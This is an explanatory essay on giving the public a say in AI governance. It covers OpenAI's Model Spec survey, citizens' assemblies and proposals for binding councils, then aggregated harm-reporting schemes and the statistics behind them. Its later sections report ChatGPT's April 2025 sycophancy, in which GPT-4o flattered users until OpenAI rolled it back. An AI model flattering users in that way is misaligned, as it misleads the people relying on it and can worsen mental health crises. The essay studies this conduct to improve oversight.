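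OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns in them, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. One person can't read the answers of a million people, but the researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent.

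OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the survey could not reveal. OpenAI also says that a proposal is less likely to succeed the higher the rule ranks in its chain of command.

The results fell into three groups:

- **Adopted.** OpenAI clarified its rule on political persuasion. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results. The new text allows content written for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included this wording in its October edition, which the company has since replaced.
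- **Deferred.** A large share of participants wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said that it intended to allow this, but wanted more research and better safeguards first.
- **Rejected.** Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because campaigns could use it to target individuals on a huge scale.

The October edition applied this refusal even to users who want to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may offer relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him, because anyone could then get targeted propaganda by posing as the target.

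OpenAI had a good reason to overrule its participants here. They had judged single replies, and nobody had asked them to consider a campaign sending millions of tailored messages. Their preferences are therefore weak evidence about what the rule should be, and they might have changed their minds after discussing it. But OpenAI did not go back to ask them or check its final wording with them. It names greater legitimacy as one of its main aims, and admits that a largely automated process may not provide enough because people find the automated steps hard to interpret.

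The survey changed a published text, but it is harder to tell whether it also changed ChatGPT. Models often do not yet follow the latest text and, as OpenAI acknowledges, training can accidentally teach them to depart from it. A clarification to the text may also describe what a model already did.

Hitzig and colleagues have since released the participants' criteria as a research dataset covering 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and they caution that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. Such a summary loses minority views first. When 982 people ranked new replies, they preferred the one that scored better on the criteria only a little over 60 per cent of the time, so even a detailed record of a group's values only modestly predicts what one person wants.

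### What came of earlier consultations

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and evaluate principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore reports that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. She takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as legitimise it. Anthropic used most of the public's text only for research, but Ovadya and colleagues report that it used one clause to train a model it later deployed.

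Anthropic did not repeat the exercise for the constitution it published in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote that document with input from Claude and a few outside experts. Anthropic had the means to consult far more people. In one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them.

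OpenAI's first attempt, a 2023 grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported. Meta has involved more people. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality platform. It held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, and asked more than 1,000 people at each about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep their data.

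| Exercise | Who took part | What it produced | Effect on a released system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A research model | One clause used in training a deployed model |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams | Prototype methods | None clearly traceable |
| Meta's AI forums, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each | Considered opinions for Meta's staff | Advice on policy and products, with no specific change clearly traceable |
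| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users | An account of people's uses and hopes | None clearly traceable |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | New wording in the Model Spec | Uncertain |

A consultation may influence staff without leaving evidence, so the last column could understate what these exercises achieved. But without evidence, people outside the company have no basis for giving it credit. All five exercises collected general views on how AI should behave, and none let the public decide whether to roll back an update or retire a model.

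### Measuring how much power changes hands

The Democracy Levels, a six-level scale by Ovadya and colleagues, can show how much decision-making power a company gave up in each of these exercises. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving the machine has taken over from the human. A company can be at different levels for different issues, and can limit a binding commitment to a set period, such as two years.

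They place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at about level 1, because the public's principles informed a model but Anthropic decided what to do with them. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, alter, accept or reject the principles. A binding promise to adopt them could have taken it to level 3.

OpenAI's 2025 survey also belongs at level 1 because OpenAI chose the prompts, inferred the proposals and decided whether to accept them. To reach level 2, OpenAI would have had to let participants decide the wording, and it would have had to commit beforehand to the grounds on which it could reject that wording.

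The levels measure only power. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, asking, among other things, whether participants represent the population, know enough, have time to deliberate and can withstand manipulation. Meta's Oversight Board and its forums show why both measures matter. The board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions about individual posts. Its rulings on posts bind Meta, which puts them at level 4, but Meta never designed the board to represent the public. The forums are more representative but have no power.

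By these standards, making OpenAI's survey binding would have been unwise because its participants had been told so little about the risks. The scale also puts a consultation that leads the company to rewrite a rule at the same level, level 1, as one that nobody at the company reads. To get credit for listening, an operator would have to show what it changed as well as which level it had reached.

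Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for handing over power where a decision affects outsiders, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are serious enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is a decision to significantly alter a model that many people depend on economically or emotionally. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT‑4o fits that description. An operator could promise, for instance, that any plan to retire a model with more than a stated number of regular users would automatically start an outside review with power to extend the notice period. That would be level 4 for one narrow decision and would leave the operator in control of everything else.

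### How an assembly reaches a judgement

A citizens' assembly starts with a remit, the question its members must answer. An organiser, ideally independent of whoever commissioned the assembly, invites people at random, then selects among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Over several days or months, the members hear from and question experts and affected people, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

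Two European cases show how much an assembly's influence depends on how its recommendations are handled. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the matter to a binding referendum, in which 66 per cent voted for repeal. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 150-member Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but he rejected some and the resulting law weakened many others. The French members had deliberated no less seriously, but they lacked a reliable link between their recommendations and a decision.

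Assemblies are slower than surveys. They take months, and AI companies update their models far more often. This makes assemblies better suited to setting lasting rules, such as what notice people should get before a company retires a model, than to deciding on a particular update. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In September 2026, it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for running these assemblies and deliberations.

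### Proposals from 2026 and how they would bind anyone

Landemore's plan would begin with the companies, because no government has two-way contact with as many people as they do. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Her scheme has three tiers:

1. Leading AI models ask people around the world what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models draft a short statement that most people could accept and show where regions disagree.
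2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
3. Countries hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

The first tier has the most obvious weaknesses, and Landemore acknowledges several. It would leave out people who don't use these products. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. A summary written by such models could shift the world's answers towards the models' own. Landemore proposes that several models check each other's work, but a few companies would still control them all.

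She replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. This is a fair defence of starting imperfectly, but a correction may take a long time. American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote.

Landemore's constitution would be binding in the same sense as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and violators would damage their reputations. She adds that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. Those penalties would have real force, but the governments and AI companies that would have to impose them are also among those who could face them.

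In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman soon made the same pledge. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, doubt that such statements can stop the race, because each company and country fears that the others will carry on.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a parable game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. If the AI race is like this, nobody has to be forced to slow down, but each side needs assurance that the others are slowing down too. That requires inspection and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who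 are hired by the companies and use thresholds the companies set can't reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang would turn to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

Such an assembly would have influence only if the US and Chinese governments and the companies believed it, and its members would depend on technical inspectors for their facts. The argument also fails if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even when it is sure the others will hold back. Landemore and Tang deny that it is, but a government that expects the leader in AI to gain a lasting military advantage may see it that way. Their assembly also concerns the speed at which companies build new models, so it would affect systems already in use only indirectly.

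Frazier's proposal has the firmest mechanism. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three AI constitutions from candidates submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its model on one of the three to win federal contracts that carried this condition. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behaved, and could call the council back if new capabilities made one of them inadequate.

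No company would have to comply, but few would want to give up government business. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend the council's influence. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, this would be close to level 3 for the models the government buys, but companies could still decide alone about the models they sell to everyone else.

The council would choose among constitutions drafted by others, so much would depend on who drafted them. AI companies have the most expertise and could fill the list with documents that differ little on what matters to the companies. CAISI would also help to prepare the training material, vet the candidates and decide when to recommend a review, which would give the sitting administration several ways to influence the result. The plan also covers only Americans, and it applies only to the text of a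 constitution, so a company could follow its chosen text faithfully and still withdraw a model overnight.

### When consultation becomes publicity

A company can consult the public, do what it had already planned, and still benefit from being able to say that people were involved. Frazier calls this "participation washing". Arnstein made the same complaint about American cities. On her ladder of participation, a survey counts only as consultation, and she observed that officials who go no further than consultation measure participation by how many people attend meetings or answer a questionnaire.

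Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena studied 22 documents from three American cases in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (October 2026). They argue that institutions record participation in forms they can process, such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports. These forms have room for requests to adjust a system but not for demands that it not be used at all, so such demands tend to disappear from the record. They call this the legibility trap and think it can catch officials who act in good faith.

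In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff have used an algorithm since 2016 to score the risk to children when someone reports suspected abuse. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings on the project. But the stakeholders named in its records were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The families whom the algorithm scores don't appear as participants in any of the documents. Presenters at the meetings assured people that the tool would use only data the county already held. Some affected families had a more basic objection, that the system treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The official record doesn't show that the county considered this objection, or even rejected it.

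Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. When the council voted on the contract in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told it that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. One councillor answered that crime victims wanted the police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this answer turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference among others, which those others could outweigh. The contract went ahead. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, but let them bypass the council in emergencies they defined themselves.

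Oakland, California, partly avoided this problem. After residents organised against a planned surveillance centre, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected. Unlike Allegheny County, which carried out its engagement and then reported it, Oakland's council can't lawfully approve the technology until engagement has taken place.

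The commission still only advises, so it would rank no higher than placation, the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder. But it constrains the council more than that rung suggests, because the council cannot legally skip it. The ladder ranks participation mainly by who makes the decision, and gives less weight to what the decision-maker must do first. This distinction matters for AI because operators are more likely to accept a duty to wait for outside advice than to give up the decision.

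Oakland's protection was incomplete in practice. A legal right to be consulted is of little use without information about the subject, and the commission's nine volunteer members had no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit also accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

Pandey and Saxena chose their three cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so the cases can't show how common it is. Official documents also can't show whether a meeting changed an official's mind if nobody recorded it. Their theory is rather hard to refute, since they count even Detroit's ordinance, which gave the council a vote it had lacked, as an example of the trap in legislation. But the contrast between Allegheny and Oakland doesn't depend on the theory, because anyone can see it by comparing the wording of the rules.

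An AI operator could copy Oakland's rule by promising not to make certain changes, such as rewriting its model's political guidelines, until an outside commission had reported. But the company could drop that promise whenever it became inconvenient, whereas Oakland's police can't repeal a city ordinance. A law or a contract with a large customer would be harder for the company to escape. The commission would need paid staff and a right to see internal test results, and someone would need to be able to sue the company for ignoring the commission.

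## Collecting reports of harm from users and others affected

Surveys and citizens' assemblies cover only the questions their organizers thought to ask. OpenAI probably would not have consulted the public about sycophancy before April 2025, but ChatGPT's users found it by using the product. Reports like theirs can reveal problems nobody was looking for, but only if someone collects them, notices what they have in common and can act on them.

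Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied how to organise this with several groups of co-authors. They call the method aggregated individual reporting, and Dai and colleagues define it by three parts:

1. People affected by one particular system report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
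3. Certain results lead the administrator to act.

Reports must concern a specific AI system, so that problems can be traced to something an operator can change. Someone must also compare the reports, not just answer each one, because one bad experience may be a fluke, whereas a hundred similar ones probably point to a fault. Dai and colleagues imagine OpenAI collecting ChatGPT transcripts with users' notes, restoring the previous model if the reports reveal widespread dangerous flattery, and then examining why its own tests had missed it. When they revised their proposal in June 2026, they knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for any AI system.

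### Who should run the scheme

The administrator could be the operator, a client organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. The choice affects what the administrator can learn and do.

| Administrator | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Knows when it changed the system, can look up further data and can fix the fault itself | May define the problem too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret |
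| A client, such as a hospital that has bought an AI tool | Knows how its own staff use the tool, can change its guidelines at once and can press the supplier for a correction | Sees only its own use and can't change the model |
| An outsider, such as a government agency or a charity | Can use publicity or the courts against an unwilling operator | Knows little beyond what people report and can't fix the fault |

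The operator of a general chatbot would probably have to collect most reports of harm itself, since only the operator can put a report button beside every answer. But it could send a copy of each report, with the reporter's permission, to an outside body for independent analysis. The operator could still act quickly, but it would find it much harder to hide a pattern of harm.

### Incident databases, bug bounties and chat analysis

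Several existing methods resemble collecting reports from users and others affected. One is the AI Incident Database, a public website that collects events involving any AI system. Most of its entries come from the news, so counting them mainly measures what journalists have covered. One entry records that police in New Orleans used facial recognition software that the city had banned. This is useful to know, but it concerns police conduct and doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes.

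In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its product. It usually fixes each flaw separately, without studying the reports together to learn about the system. Bounties also attract people with technical skill, who may not be the people the system harms.

Anthropic's Clio takes in far more than a reporting system does, including conversations with people who would never complain. It groups conversations with Claude by subject, so that staff can discover uses they had not expected. But a transcript seldom records what happened afterwards. Someone who received bad medical advice may have thanked the model and fallen ill a week later. A transcript also leaves out the user's family. Only Anthropic can decide to run the analysis. Dai and colleagues see reporting as a supplement to such methods.

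### From a share of the reports to a risk of harm

Suppose people over 65 make up 10 per cent of a system's users but file 17.5 per cent of the reports. The system may be harming them more than others, or they may be more willing to complain. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out how much an administrator can conclude from such figures.

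Their method relies on two numbers. The first, β, compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Here it is 17.5 ÷ 10, or 1.75. The other, b, is a limit on how readily the group reports: for each harm its members suffer, they file at most b times as many reports as the average user does. If the ratio of shares is at least β and this limit holds, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The reasoning is simple. The number of reports per person in a group equals the number of harms per person multiplied by the number of reports per harm. If over-65s file 1.75 times as many reports per person as the average user, and readiness to report can explain a factor of at most b, a higher rate of harm must explain the rest.

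With b = 1.25, the over-65s' risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. For example, 10,000 users might have filed 400 reports, 70 of them from the 1,000 users over 65. If people file one report for every two harms on average, the 400 reports represent 800 harms, a rate of 8 per cent. The over-65s file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm, or 0.625, so their 70 reports represent at least 112 harms. Their rate is therefore at least 11.2 per cent, which is 1.4 times the average.

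With b = 2, we cannot tell from the same reports whether the system harms over-65s more often than other users. The over-65s might be reporting every harm, in which case their 70 reports would mean only 70 harms, a rate of 7 per cent. The formula gives a lower limit of 1.75 ÷ 2, or 0.875, so the system could be harming them less often than other users.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on b, which nobody can work out from the reports alone. An administrator has to assume a value or estimate it from other evidence, and must also know each group's share of the users. OpenAI could probably say what share of ChatGPT's accounts are in Brazil, but it may not know how many of its users are blind, and nobody has a list of all the strangers an AI agent might contact.

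The formula also detects only harm that affects some groups more than others. If a fault affects everyone about equally, each group's share of the reports stays close to its share of the users, however many reports arrive. The flattery of April 2025 was largely this kind of fault. To catch it, an administrator would have to compare the number of reports before and after an update instead of comparing groups.

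### Checking after every report

An administrator who wants to stop a harm early will check the figures often, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for data that is checked only once. If the test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when used once, an administrator who uses it every day and stops at the first alarming result runs a higher risk, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

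Schuemie, Bu and colleagues measured the effect in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022), using American health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccinations. They listed 93 conditions that the vaccine almost certainly does not cause, such as a bruised toe, so they could treat any alarm as false. They then tested for a link every month for nine months. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent but got 28.0 per cent when they compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year.

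Correcting for the repeated checks reduced this only to 18.3 per cent. Also correcting for bias, meaning lasting differences between the people being compared, reduced it to 5.4 per cent. Another design, which compared each vaccinated person with themselves at other times, had so little bias that it needed neither correction. Bias was thus a bigger problem than repeated checking, and it is probably worse in volunteered reports than in health records, because people choose whether to report. Even a careful test will be unreliable if the administrator has guessed b badly.

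A sequential test solves the problem of repeated checking. The version that worked best for Dai and colleagues resembles a series of bets by a gambler who starts with £1 and predicts before each report that it will come from someone over 65. At the highest stake the test allows, a report from that group multiplies his money by 1.825 and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. If over-65s file 17.5 per cent of the reports, the bets are fair because his average multiplier is 0.175 × 1.825 + 0.825 × 0.825, which equals 1. If they file a smaller share, he loses money on average.

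A gambler whose bets are fair or worse has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever turning £1 into £10, however long he plays. So if his money reaches £10, the administrator has good evidence that the group's true share of the reports is above 17.5 per cent. The 10 per cent limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, so the administrator can check after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm above that.

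Testing many groups at once creates a similar problem. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent risk for each, an administrator could expect about three false alarms even if no group's share was too high. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the permitted risk by the number of groups (a Bonferroni correction), so each of the 29 gamblers has to reach £290 instead of £10. This delays a true alarm less than one might expect, because a gambler multiplies his money with each win.

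Group size matters more. When two groups suffer harm at the same rate, the tests flag the larger one sooner. The tests would be slowest to flag harm to speakers of a minority language, whom a survey would probably also miss, unless the administrator made a special effort to collect their reports.

### How many reports the tests needed

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on two cases where the people harmed were already known. One was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run, takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Dai and colleagues replayed its myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, dividing people into 29 groups by age and sex.

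With β set at 2, a group had to file more than twice its expected share of the reports to raise an alarm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, two days before regulators opened vaccination to those aged 12 to 15. Later research confirmed that young men were most at risk, and the test might have found this with less data than the researchers used.

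The replay considered only myocarditis, which doctors had already begun to suspect. It therefore shows how quickly reports can reveal who is at risk once somebody knows what harm to look for. An administrator facing an unfamiliar fault in a chatbot would first have to recognise that dozens of differently worded complaints described the same problem.

The other case was mortgage lending, where journalists at *The Markup* had found large racial disparities in American loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants in similar financial health. No reporting scheme existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one using about 183,000 rejected applicants at three large lenders. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups in which lenders had rejected unusually many financially healthy people.

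They also varied who complained. In the most helpful pattern, 90 per cent of rejected applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10 per cent of those in the worst financial position did. In the least helpful pattern, these figures were reversed, so most reports came from people whom a fair lender might also have rejected. The betting test gave these results:

| Case | β | Reports before the first alarm | First group flagged |
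|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, real reports | 2.0 | 61 | Men aged 18 to 29 |
| Vaccines, real reports | 3.0 | 80 | Men aged 18 to 29 |
| Mortgages, most helpful reporting | 1.2 | 638 on average | True risk 1.70 times the average |
| Mortgages, most helpful reporting | 1.8 | 16,425 on average | True risk 1.98 times the average |
| Mortgages, least helpful reporting | 1.2 | 403 on average | True risk 1.65 times the average |
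| Mortgages, least helpful reporting | 1.8 | 4,629 on average | True risk 1.76 times the average |

So a small increase in β can multiply the number of reports needed. In one of the 100 simulations used to produce the figure of 16,425, the test had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. With unhelpful reporting, the test raised alarms sooner, but the groups it flagged were somewhat less at risk.

A faster test can be less useful. When β was 1.6 and reporting was least helpful, a test based on an approximation that holds only for large samples needed an average of 271 reports to flag a group. But the groups it flagged had a true risk only 1.05 times the average, so the alarm was nearly worthless. The betting test needed 1,688 reports in the same conditions and found groups at 1.71 times the average risk.

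A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might receive 16,000 reports in a day. A specialised tool in a single hospital might never receive that many, so its administrator would have to look for large differences or read the reports individually.

### What followed from four reporting schemes

Detecting a pattern doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. According to Dai and colleagues, VAERS has the best record because its staff watch for any side effect that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Such a pattern leads to further research and to warnings for doctors and the public. The agencies that run the system can also change official advice on who should receive a vaccine without first having to persuade a reluctant manufacturer.

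The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the company concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from patterns in these complaints, although academics who analysed them in aggregate found worrying trends. Influence of this kind is hard to see from outside, so they may have missed some. But the bureau's procedure shows a weakness in the right to an answer, since a company can reply to every complainant without fixing the problem behind their complaints.

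Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had no power over YouTube, but in 2020 it released a browser extension that let people flag videos they regretted watching there. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Findings*, 37,380 people volunteered and flagged 3,362 videos. MalaysiaNow's *YouTube keeps recommending regrettable videos to users* (2021) noted that the flags came from only 1,622 volunteers, so about 96 per cent reported nothing.

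YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71 per cent of the flagged videos, and the rate of regret was 60 per cent higher in countries where English is not the main language, according to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform’s own policies, study finds* (2021). The 71 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how much viewing starts from a recommendation. The difference between countries is more informative because it compares rates, and no individual viewer could have discovered it.

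YouTube responded publicly to the study but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. The Statesman reported that almost 200 of the videos YouTube had recommended to volunteers later disappeared from the site, after a combined 160 million views. YouTube may have removed some of them because of the study, but it removes many videos anyway.

Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) built FairFare, a tool for drivers who work through ride-hailing apps, with a Colorado trade union that wanted a law on pay transparency. A bill had failed in 2023, and some organisers blamed the companies' lobbyists, who could quote internal data that the union couldn't check. Through FairFare, 45 drivers shared the records of 76,625 Uber rides, which showed that Uber kept an average of 30 per cent of what passengers paid before tips.

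In June 2024 Colorado passed a bill that has required ride-hailing companies, since February 2025, to show drivers and passengers how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with a "direct legislative impact", but its developers are more cautious. Their evidence is an interview with two union organisers, who said the data had helped them in negotiations and influenced the bill's language. The developers can't trace any particular wording to the data, and they admit that the organisers may not have wanted to criticise research partners.

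FairFare's data also contradicted some of what drivers believed. Those who answered a survey guessed that Uber kept 55 per cent of their fares, but it actually kept 33 per cent. They thought 21 per cent would be fair. Organisers found that extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber had kept 80 per cent or more, were better for campaigning than averages. But the tool copied every ride a driver had made, so drivers could not send in only their worst ones. An AI reporting scheme could similarly ask some volunteers to share all their conversations for a month, so that analysts could compare bad experiences with ordinary ones.

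### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI systems already in use. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that doctors in a large American hospital system sent through a scribe made by the company Abridge. The data covered 470 doctors and 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025.

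Doctors commented on only 467 of those appointments, fewer than one in a hundred. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent no comments, while one sent 151, almost a third of the total. After setting aside 77 comments unrelated to safety, the researchers used software to group the rest by subject. The largest group, 18.5 per cent, concerned medication, including misspelt drug names, wrong doses and poor instructions for gradually reducing a drug. Other doctors complained that the scribe had recorded conditions the patient didn't have, or had attributed one person's words to another.

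Another 17.2 per cent of the safety comments were about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented very often. In the formula, sleep medicine had a very large b. An administrator who counted comments without checking who had sent them would have wrongly concluded that the scribe handles sleep disorders badly.

The comments show that certain dangerous errors happen, but not how often, and many doctors may correct a mistake in the notes without reporting it. In a separate survey covering several scribe products, some doctors said the notes were accurate and needed little editing, while others described invented diagnoses. The researchers therefore treat the comments as a warning, not as a measure of risk. They don't report that the comments led to any change in the product. The comments also came only from doctors, although patients bear the consequences of a wrong dose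 and may be the only people who know that the notes misquote them.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People also describe their experiences where no reporting scheme exists. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7 per cent of posts in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. Posts about attachment to ChatGPT or companionship with it rose from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Both began to climb soon after OpenAI released GPT‑4o in May 2024.

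The researchers then replayed the posts day by day to see how early someone could have noticed. They used software to sort the posts into topics and applied a sequential test to check whether a chosen topic had grown by more than 5 per cent over its earlier level. The test raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update made GPT‑4o's behaviour a public issue.

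This result benefits from hindsight, because the researchers chose to monitor therapy when they already knew it had become important. It also depended on how they defined the topic. The test never raised an alert when it used topics learned from the forum's first few months, because the software had too few early posts to recognise the subject well. The successful version used topics relearned in April 2024. Someone monitoring the forum at the time might have chosen the wrong topic or defined it poorly, and missed the change.

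Posts about therapy can also increase without an increase in harm. In a fifth of those posts, the writers said ChatGPT had improved their lives. People who post on Reddit are more likely than the general population to be young, male, white and educated, so they may not resemble ChatGPT's other users. The alert would have given OpenAI good reason to investigate, but not enough reason to restrict anything.

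It is unclear how much the alert would have added to what OpenAI knew. In August 2024, the company published a safety document for GPT‑4o that listed emotional reliance on the model as a possible concern. A year later, Altman said OpenAI had been following such attachment closely "for the past year or so". An outside alert would still have let other people ask the company what it had found.

OpenAI's economists reported in September 2025 that only 1.9 per cent of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or emotional matters. But in the week after GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o, at least 30 per cent of the 1,332 forum posts complaining about the change involved an emotional connection. A use that accounts for few messages can matter a great deal to the people concerned, so an operator that only counts messages is likely to underestimate their reaction.

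### Why the GPT‑4o complaints succeeded

The complaints of April 2025 led to a rollback within days, without a formal reporting scheme. Dai and colleagues suggest that the social network X partly served as one. Likes and reposts spread the most striking examples and gave OpenAI a rough count of how many people agreed that something was wrong.

ChatGPT's flattery was unusually easy to publicize because it affected people whatever they used ChatGPT for, a single screenshot could demonstrate it, and the results were often funny. Some users deliberately provoked absurd answers and posted them, acting more like amateur testers than victims. Dai and colleagues think OpenAI was in a sense lucky that this safety problem was so easy to share.

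Reddit posts about mental health crises from about the same time had none of these qualities. Each was a long and painful story, often told by a relative, about conversations that had lasted for weeks. Magazines later covered them, again as stories about individuals, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions. In August 2025, about three months after the first press report, OpenAI published a post about how it handles users' emotional struggles.

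A simpler explanation is that flattery was easier to fix. OpenAI only had to restore the previous version, but it isn't obvious that any earlier version would have fixed a problem that built up over weeks of conversation. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their own explanation as a conjecture. Both factors probably contributed, and we can't tell from one episode which mattered more.

Relying on widely shared posts misses many harms. A fault may affect too few people for posts about it to spread, as when a model misreads one dialect. It may also be too dull to share, like a wrong dose in a medical note, or too embarrassing to describe under one's own name. A reporting scheme helps in these cases because people can report privately and don't need followers. An analyst can then see that forty people have reported the same fault, even if none of them knew of the others.

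### False, coordinated and missing reports

Some reports will be false because people misremember, blame the AI for another person's mistake, or invent a story to damage a company. An administrator can ask reporters for the transcript and check a random sample of reports against the evidence. If a third of one group's sampled reports were false, the administrator could discount that group's other reports accordingly. Dai and colleagues also mention paying people for reports that prove correct. Payment may encourage careful reports, but it also rewards people who deliberately provoke faults, so it works only alongside such checks.

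Coordinated reports are harder to deal with. Angry customers sometimes organise to flood a product with bad reviews (review bombing), and they could do the same to a reporting scheme. The basic betting test assumes that reports arrive independently. A thousand people answering one appeal would break that assumption and could set off an alarm by themselves.

However, coordinated complaints can still be honest. Members of the Keep4o campaign organised because they had lost something they valued. It would be wrong to delete their reports or to count them as independent observations. The administrator could ask people how they had heard of the scheme, analyse campaign reports separately, and ask the same question of a random sample of users whom no campaign had approached. If that sample described the same problem, the campaign would have been right about it.

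Missing reports are probably the most common problem, as the 415 doctors who reported nothing suggest. People may not know that they can report, may find it too much trouble, or may expect nothing to come of it, so a lack of reports from a group doesn't mean that it is safe. A report button beside each answer and forms in many languages would help. The best remedy is to collect some of the evidence without relying on volunteers. For example, a hospital could pick 200 appointments at random and pay doctors to check those notes thoroughly. That would give it an error rate, which voluntary comments can't provide, however many it receives.

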